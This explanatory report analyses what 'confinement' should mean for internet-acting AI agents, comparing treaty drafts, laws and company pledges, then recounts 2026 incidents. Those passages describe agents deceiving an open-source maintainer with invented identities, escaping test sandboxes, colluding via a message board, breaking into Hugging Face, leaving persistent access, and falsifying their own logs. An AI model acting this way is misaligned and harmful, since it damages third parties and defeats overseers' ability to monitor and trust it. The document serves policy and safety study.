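# Defining confinement for AI agents that act on the open internet

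## What it means to confine an AI system that acts through the internet

In computer security, confinement means limiting what a running program can send to, or do to, anything outside itself. The computer scientist Butler Lampson named the problem in 1973, when he was considering programs that shared one large machine. Researchers later applied the word to artificial intelligence, at first to hypothetical systems locked in a laboratory. It now has to cover commercial systems that people use to do work on the internet. A state that wanted assurance about a rival's AI might well ask the rival to promise to keep it confined.

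An AI system can change things on the other side of the world in the course of ordinary work, even if its weights never leave the computer where they are stored. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Most readers would take a promise to confine an AI system to be about the weights, and these do need protection, because anyone who copies the file that contains them can run the model.

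### One task, step by step

Suppose a bicycle shop has moved, and its owner asks an AI agent to correct the address in an online directory of local businesses. Volunteers run the directory and accept corrections from anyone. Neither the owner nor the AI developer has ever dealt with the volunteers.

The owner's request arrives at the developer's data centre, where a program called the harness passes it to the model. The model uses its weights to compute a text output, in this case a short script and an instruction to run it. At this point the weights are in the memory of the developer's chips, only the developer's code is running, and the only change is a line in the developer's log.

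A model alone can go no further than this, because it only produces output. The harness, which some writers call "scaffolding", acts on that output, and the model and harness together make an agent. In this second step, the harness sends the script to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the script can reach. The sandbox may well be on a machine that the shop or the developer rents from a hosting company. The weights have not moved, but code that the model wrote is now running on somebody else's hardware, where its only effects are a few temporary files.

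The script then sends a web request containing the new address. Only this request, a few hundred characters long, leaves the rented machine. The script stays there, and the weights stay in the data centre. When the request reaches the directory's server, the directory's own software replaces the old address with the new one. This is the first effect on an outside system, meaning a computer, account or service that neither the developer nor the agent's user controls. The server sends a confirmation back to the harness, which logs it and shows it to the model. Even if the hosting company wipes the sandbox a second later, the new address will remain in the directory.

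Commercial products already divide the work in this way. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a design that separates the "brain" (model and harness) from the "hands" (sandboxes and other tools). The harness calls every tool by sending a name and an input, and it gets back a string of text. It has no information about what kind of machine is at the other end. An earlier version kept the harness, the log and the sandbox in one container, with the user's credentials beside whatever code the model had written. An attacker who tricked the model into reading its own surroundings could take those credentials and start new, unrestricted sessions. In the later design, a secure vault holds the credentials for many outside services. A separate proxy fetches them and makes the call, so some requests to outside systems come from the proxy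 rather than from the harness or the sandbox.

Running an agent's commands on a rented machine is also an existing practice. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which the harness stays on Anthropic's infrastructure while commands run on the customer's own computers or on those of a hosting provider such as Cloudflare or Modal. Anthropic offers this as a way to keep execution inside the customer's perimeter. It does that, but by design it also sends code off the developer's infrastructure.

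### Weight, execution and action confinement

The trace has three things in it that could stay within bounds, and each gives a different meaning to "confined".

Weight confinement means that no copy of the weights exists outside approved locations. Execution confinement means that the agent's code runs only on approved machines. Action confinement means that the agent changes outside systems only in permitted ways. The bicycle shop's agent met the condition for weight confinement throughout. It met the condition for execution confinement only if someone had approved the rented machine. Whether it met the condition for action confinement depends on what counts as permission to edit the directory.

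None of the three implies another. The cases below cover every combination in which they come apart.

| What happens | Weight confinement | Execution confinement | Action confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights to a private drive and never runs them | fails | holds | holds |
| The harness sends a calculation to a machine that the shop rents but nobody has approved, and gets the answer back | holds | fails | holds |
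| From an approved sandbox, the agent deletes a rival shop's listing | holds | holds | fails |
| The agent breaks into the directory's server and runs its script there | holds | fails | fails |
| From an approved sandbox, the agent uploads the weights to a stranger's storage account | fails | holds | fails |
| An employee copies the weights to an unapproved office server and runs the agent there; it corrects the shop's own address, as the directory allows | fails | fails | holds |

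The upload is possible only if the system is badly arranged, with the weights within reach of the sandbox. But an agent in an ordinary system could delete the listing, using the same machines, the same script and a request of about the same size as the honest correction. An inspector who checked the location of every copy of the weights and every line of running code would find nothing wrong. Incidents in 2026 in which agents acted outside their limits made this more than a theoretical possibility.

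An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, including its weights, on another machine. If nobody has approved it, self-replication will usually breach all three conditions at once, which may be why discussions of AI "escape" so often fail to distinguish them. Open-weight models are different, because weight confinement cannot apply once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A state could still make promises about where its own agents run and what they change.

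### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to run someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Designers already knew, well enough for Lampson's purposes, how to stop the service from reading or altering anything else the customer had. The service could still do its job badly, though the customer would at least have the wrong answers as evidence. It could also pass the data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent this leak.

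Lampson listed ways for the service to leak data, from the obvious to the ingenious. The service can write the data into a file that its owner collects later, or send the owner a message. It can hide a few bits in the amount of the bill, since the owner must get a copy. On a system that stops one program from writing to a file while another has it open, the service can open and close a file in a pattern that a second program reads by testing whether the file is free. It can also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program can detect the signal from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody meant for communication, a covert channel.

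Lampson gave the name total isolation to a simple form of confinement: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson called this impractical. A program on a shared machine cannot read a file or take its turn on the processor without involving the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages everything else. So Lampson relaxed the rule. A confined program may call a program that the customer trusts, but any other program it calls must also be confined. The customer determines what goes into the remaining channels that could leak information. For example, the customer works out the bill, and the program's owner can only accept or refuse it. If this control is too burdensome, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information could leak.

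People who build sandboxes for agents today face the same difficulty. An agent with no connections would be safe in Lampson's sense but useless to the bicycle shop. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agent code on Linux, notes that agents have good reason to contact model providers, software repositories and documentation sites, but the sandbox must still block them from sending data to an attacker's server.

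The main concern here is unauthorised modification, whereas Lampson worried about information leaving. He could treat unauthorised modification as a solved problem because a single supervisor stood between every program and everything it might modify. The internet has no such supervisor. The harness can block a request before it is sent, but once the request arrives, only the directory's software determines what happens to the record, and the volunteers may have written that software carelessly. Lampson's relaxed rule does not transfer well either, because it would require the developer to trust or confine every website the agent contacts. There would also be little point in having an agent if the shop's owner had to dictate each request in advance, as Lampson's customer dictates the bill. Asking the owner to approve only the riskier requests is a workable partial solution.

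Limiting the volume of traffic does not reliably limit harm, even when the only concern is leaked information. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a cap on leaked information caps the harm only under certain assumptions. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer one fragment of a customer's record to another. But two capable agents with enough shared background knowledge could settle on the most damaging fact in the record without communicating, and if that fact is whether the person has a particular diagnosis, one bit is enough to reveal it. The cap still protects the customer if the sender is not strategic, if the two agents lack the common knowledge to pick the same fact, or if the channel is too narrow to carry even that fact. The argument concerns what a cap can guarantee, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that the evidence that present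 agents could do all this is partly preliminary. A cap on traffic is also a weak limit on harmful actions, even when no second agent is involved, because a request that deletes a record can be shorter than one that corrects it.

### What the word covers now

The use of "confinement" has shifted from restricting information towards restricting actions, but no one has settled the definition. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied Lampson's problem to advanced AI, and its title still refers to leaks. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) used "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably to mean barriers against actions such as falsifying tests, hacking other computers and hiding dormant copies in a device's built-in software. It mainly dealt with systems being tested in a laboratory, where staff could unplug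 the network cable. A textbook chapter, *Confinement Problem*, also begins with Lampson, but its subject is keeping processes from "taking disallowed actions". That phrase could cover nearly any action, and the security policy determines which ones are disallowed.

More exact definitions are possible where someone controls the whole setting. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) divides agent confinement into two properties and proves that its own framework has both. "Observation confinement" means that an agent's output cannot depend on any part of the system's state that the agent's role does not let it see. "Write-authority confinement" means that an agent's step of choosing an action does not change the state. The proofs take a few lines each because the framework's rules already fix what an agent receives and what its step can alter, and nobody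 has written such rules for the internet.

### The question for treaty drafters

Suppose two states that distrust each other each agree to keep their advanced AI systems confined to their developers' infrastructure. Officials in the first state take this to mean that the model weights must stay there, while officials in the second take it to mean that the systems may act only there. Both governments could hold their reading in good faith. The bicycle shop's agent complied throughout under the first reading, but under the second it left the developer's infrastructure when the address changed.

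Existing glossaries don't settle what "sandbox" or "agent" means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the external world directly. In Anthropic's engineering post, a sandbox is a place where the model can run code and edit files, with restrictions that depend on the set-up. The safety report defines an agent partly by its pursuing goals with "little to no human oversight", whereas the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, defines agent systems by their parts, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software. A state that assigned a person to watch each system could therefore argue that it had no agents under the safety report's definition, even though the same systems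 would be agents under NIST's.

NIST comes closest to naming what is at issue. It limits its inquiry to agents that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system. The term covers the altered directory entry, but it also covers a change to the shop's own accounts, which a foreign government has little reason to care about. NIST also asked how and by what technical means anyone could limit the environment in which an agent acts, and whether agents were already in wide use on the open internet. Anthropic replied that existing security frameworks lack terms for one class of harmful outcomes from agents.

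A definition of confinement needs to be more precise when rivals rely on it than when colleagues do. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of how AI agents might be built to obey treaties, identifies two obstacles to agreements on advanced AI that bear on the definition. First, checking compliance may require monitoring so intrusive that it exposes secrets. Second, states may exploit loopholes, and so may their AI agents, with or without orders. The definition therefore has to hold up even when interpreted by AI agents that took no part in negotiating it.

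The two states also could not rely on a list of approved models. Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program, and the same weights can serve both a tightly restricted agent and an unrestricted one. The text would therefore have to describe the arrangement in which a model runs. For the bicycle shop, it would have to say whether the promise covers the weights, the script or the change of address; whether the rented machine lies inside the boundary; whether correcting a public listing counts as an action; and whether the owner's permission is enough without the volunteers'. It would also have to cover anything the agent leaves running after it stops. The drafters would have to choose between a duty to take precautions and a duty to prevent the result, and agree on what evidence of the whole episode the other government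 could ask to see.

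## What treaty drafts, laws and company pledges say now

Only some existing documents treat confinement as a matter of model weights, so two rival governments cannot simply adopt that meaning. These are the leading developers' security standards, one part of the European Union's code of practice and one part of California's frontier AI law. The most detailed treaty drafts restrict training and computer chips instead. Two American texts from 2026 concern what a model does to other people's computers, wherever its weights are.

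These texts differ mostly because their writers feared different things. Company security teams feared thieves, while the treaty drafters feared the next generation of models. The American texts of 2026 came out as agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

### Standards written against theft

A developer's safety framework is a published policy that names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will then apply. These frameworks mainly confine the model's weights. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required that models with certain dangerous capabilities have security that would defeat most attackers' attempts at "stealing model weights". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also tied security levels to capability levels, on the reasoning that anyone who holds the weights can remove a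 model's safeguards. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic rewrote its own in early 2026, so a treaty that referred to one would have to specify the version.

The boundary in such a standard is the company's own secured systems, and the expected offender is a person. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, because the models would add little to what those states could already do. That exclusion may be reasonable for a company, but theft by a third state is one of the likelier ways for a promise between two rival states to fail.

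In May 2025, Anthropic announced a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. The limit is designed to prevent theft. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at the capped rate, which would give staff a chance to notice. Like any cap on traffic, it does not stop short harmful requests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 goes further towards covering a model's actions. It lists autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources, as a subject for research, without the firm thresholds that apply to biological or cyber capabilities. It also sets out several arguments a company could make that a capable model is safe enough to deploy. One is that the surrounding system limits what the model can do even if the model attempts something severely harmful. This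 is action confinement, though the framework doesn't call it that, and it covers only harm that OpenAI counts as severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitment addresses unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. The code uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" to include cases where a model sends its own weights out of the system they belong in, as well as cases where someone else takes them. A developer is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for a rule about keeping weights secret, but it would make less sense for a rule about a model's actions,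 since a weaker model can still delete a stranger's records.

### Drafts written to limit capability

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their agreement would stop anyone from building it until it could be done safely. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

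The physical boundary in this scheme surrounds the hardware. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar thresholds and gives the treaty language in full. Each state would have to ensure that every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips is in a facility declared to an international agency. Sixteen such chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. The state would be responsible for compliance by companies and individuals within its jurisdiction. The agency's council could grant exceptions to the training limits, by a two-thirds vote, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

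*Article II* of the treaty defines artificial intelligence to include "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". The other fifteen definitions deal instead with superintelligence, training, chips and verification, and they mention weights only as what training changes. None defines an agent, a sandbox or confinement. The definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". A better harness changes no parameters, so under this definition a developer could make an existing model a far more effective agent without using a listed method.

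Suppose the treaty were in force and an agent deleted a rival bicycle shop's listing. Scher and colleagues would have monitors first establish whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The monitors would find an existing model running in a declared facility, which the treaty allows. A copy of the model on a small private server would not necessarily breach the rule on chip location either. Many large models run on eight chips, and clusters below the 16-chip threshold may stay outside declared facilities, provided that nobody links them together, moves them to avoid monitoring or uses them for banned training.

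Scher and colleagues chose computing power because a state can verify it. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, while web requests have no such bottleneck. If the agreement worked, no one would train the agents they worry about most. But the plan depends on existing models being tolerable, and in their abstract they promise continued access to "current, safe AI applications". In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Since then it has been harder to assume that current AI applications are safe.

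The annotated draft provides that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, because it would be nearly impossible to prove that a secret project had that aim. Enforcement can then rely on measuring whether a project exceeded the limits instead of establishing what its developers intended. This approach deserves wider use, but texts about conduct do not yet contain an equivalent.

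Neither draft has any legal force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement, and the annotated draft says it is an illustration written by people who are not experts in international law.

At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on a set of red lines. Under the first, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so a system that built such a successor from scratch without that approval and assistance would cross the line even if it never copied its own weights.

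This rule treats the AI system as the offender and sets the boundary at a human decision, without referring to any place. It does not specify whose approval counts, so a thief who stole the weights and told the system to copy itself would have given explicit human approval. The words "be able to" also make the rule a limit on capability, since a system that could copy itself without approval would break the rule even if it never did so. Later work, some of it Chinese, has tried to define self-replication more exactly. Two of the other red lines do cover actions, ruling out AI systems that take actions to gain undue power and systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. The statement does not bind any government or company.

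### Reporting rules that wait for harm

Governments have mostly approached the problem through incident reports. Under the EU code, a developer tracks and reports serious incidents over a model's whole life, including its development. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, which can be death or serious injury to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the law that protects fundamental rights. The code gives a developer five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes both the exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks. That single clause therefore covers weights and some outside actions, but only when the breach is serious. The AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2026.

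California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar mixture. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three categories of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises; and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds a fourth, a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The statute counts this only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and only outside evaluations designed to elicit the deception. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

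*California SB 53* (2025) does cover conduct, through its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. During drafting, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature record of the amendments.

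Within a year, that choice left the Hugging Face breach outside California's SB 53, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A break-in with no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage doesn't meet the law's tests of harm, and the one category without such a test requires the model to have deceived its own developer. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both, considers the veto a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built on the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks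 and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A state legislature has good reasons not to regulate the federal government, but the exclusion would matter more in a treaty, because a government's own AI agents would be among the first things the other governments asked about.

### Texts written to govern conduct

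On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The commitment most relevant to confinement is in the first layer, where the companies promised to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

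That phrase covers any act it describes by a model against a technical system, wherever the weights are or the code runs. It sets no threshold of harm, so the bicycle shop's agent could breach it by deleting one record. The first layer applies during training as well as deployment, and the quoted wording contains no exception for tests. The lack of an exception matters because of what prompted the wording. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta about models that had got out of test environments.

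The Accord comes closer than any of the other texts to a plain rule of action confinement, but it is among the weakest in law because it created no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. The word "unintended" also leaves open whose intention counts. On the most natural reading, a company would not violate this promise if it meant its model to break into a competitor's server.

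The phrase may soon be defined more exactly. The Accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If each company writes its own standard, there could be six different rules for what a model may do to other people's systems. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practice, which might make their rules more alike.

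The other text about conduct is a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. In late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was in the Homeland Security Committee as H.R. 9917, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

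The sponsors' draft, dated 13 July, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, to cut off its users and to shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps after a "covered incident". Any of four events would qualify:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
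- a model's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that alters its own safety restrictions and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the rule covers behaviour much more broadly. It sets no threshold of harm, so on a literal reading a developer would have 15 days to report an agent that deleted a listing in pursuit of an unintended goal. The rule is narrow in another respect, because it considers only what the developer or operator intended, regardless of what the owner of the damaged system wanted. It would not cover an agent that broke into a foreign ministry on its operator's instructions.

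The bill's exception for testing has attracted more attention than its rule. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception is sound in principle, because testers try to provoke sabotage and concealment, and a developer that had to report every success might test less. But the Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors cited when they introduced the bill, began inside such a test. Broadband Breakfast notes a second gap, since the bill covers systems offered to third parties and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exception was probably not a response to the breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure by three days and OpenAI's admission by eight.

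Homeland Security lawyers could try to argue that the exception ended when the models left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and a third party's server is not one. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A developer could say that the whole evaluation was structured, even though its effects were not. SB 53 is a little better on this point because its exemption covers only evaluations designed to bring out the behaviour in question, and a test of hacking skill inside a sandbox is not designed to make models break into systems outside it.

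The bill also applies only to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. An intelligence agency's private agent brings in no revenue, so it would fall outside the bill, much as federal activity falls outside part of SB 53. American lawmakers wrote these rules for companies, and a treaty that copied their wording would also exclude such government agents.

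### The texts side by side

The table gives each text's position in December 2026. For the company frameworks it uses the 2025 versions.

| Text and status | What it restricts | Boundary | Whose act | Main exceptions | Written to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks (company policy) | Mainly access to weights | The developer's secured systems | Thieves and some insiders | In Anthropic's, states that target the company | Prevent theft |
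| EU code of practice (voluntary, supports a binding law) | Loss of weights; it also requires reports of cyberattacks and other serious harm | Secured systems for weights; seriousness for incidents | Thieves, insiders and the model | For security, models weaker than one with public weights | Prevent theft and track harm |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement and the annotated treaty (proposals) | New training and large chip clusters | FLOP limits and declared facilities | States, and anyone in their jurisdiction | Small clusters; activities the agency approves | Limit capability |
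| Beijing red line on copying (scientists' statement) | Self-copying and self-improvement | Explicit human approval | The AI system | Whatever a human approves and assists | Limit capability |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nothing directly; it requires reports on weights, loss of control, catastrophe and deception | Mostly a threshold of harm | Thieves and the model | Lawful federal activity; evaluations designed to elicit deception | Track harm |
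| White House Accord (voluntary; internal standards due by 31 January 2027) | Hacking of, and access to, technical systems | Whatever is "unintended" | The model, through company controls | None in the quoted wording | Govern conduct |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill in committee) | Unintended goals, concealment and resistance to shutdown | The developer's or operator's intentions | The model | Structured testing; systems not offered to third parties | Govern conduct |

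## What happened when agents acted outside their limits in 2026

Between July and September 2026, three AI developers, a British government institute, a security firm and Australian officials reported that agents had reached systems they were not supposed to reach. Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill at the time. Headline writers called several of these incidents escapes, but whether an agent escaped is a poor guide to whether it changed anything outside. It is more useful to ask which of the three kinds of confinement failed and whether anything remained afterwards.

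### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that agents practise breaking into, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It used Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and the other five models in the remaining 44.

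According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the contents, and it tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. In another part of the incident, an agent left public messages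 offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents did so.

The agents did all of this through internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed so that they could download tools. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of this happened, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service and helped remove what the agents had left there. AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that a few actions had limited effects and that several attempts failed only because a person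 was alert.

AISI cautioned that the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, so neither model was in its publicly available form. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the task, which led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. But the agent sometimes went beyond the scope even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI described its evidence as mixed and could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. It also warned that a few events under these specific conditions cannot show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

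This closely resembles the case of the agent that deletes a rival shop's listing from an approved sandbox. Action confinement failed, and the accounts and materials outlasted the agents that made them. Execution confinement is harder to judge, because AISI did not specify whether the agent's code ran. A member of the public who suspected a trick had opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. AISI also reported nothing about either model's weights.

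### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got past their network limits while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They were running in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from a store that OpenAI hosted internally, and they found a way out through that store.

Warning signs had appeared in the spring. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents first wrote a file to the store on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More notes followed, and agents came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. On the same day, other agents that had a permitted route to web content used leaked login tokens to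 set up a relay program on Hugging Face's platform. Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and the disallowed internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store and caused an outage. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, although the leaders of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI described the outage at a security conference in August, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.

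Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. They rebuilt the message board by another method and, two days later, found and shared working credentials that 14 Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to The Record, Hugging Face's early findings included no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents did alter a private code repository, but nobody merged or released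 the change.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own research systems. On 20 July, staff connected this activity with the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role the next day. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents as the attackers, and the alert that started its inquiry was about separate activity.

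By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research models involved, but it did not say whether any copy had left its systems before then. This matters because agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July, though no source reports that they took weights.

Individual agents also left a lot in place when they stopped. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created in its own package store, and disabled 311 repositories there that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

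OpenAI invited staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol the rest. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought the results would be useful to the group and because they were inclined to help their peers.

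Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as proof of success, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for solutions. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the agents could have handed in the strings they already had.

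The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and as far as they could see, all of these entries were small tests. A treaty inspector who relied on an agent's logs would have to allow for false entries.

The three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could redact non-public information, though they reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. Because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

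### Anthropic, Meta and a shared testing company

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. Irregular, an outside testing company, had provided the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

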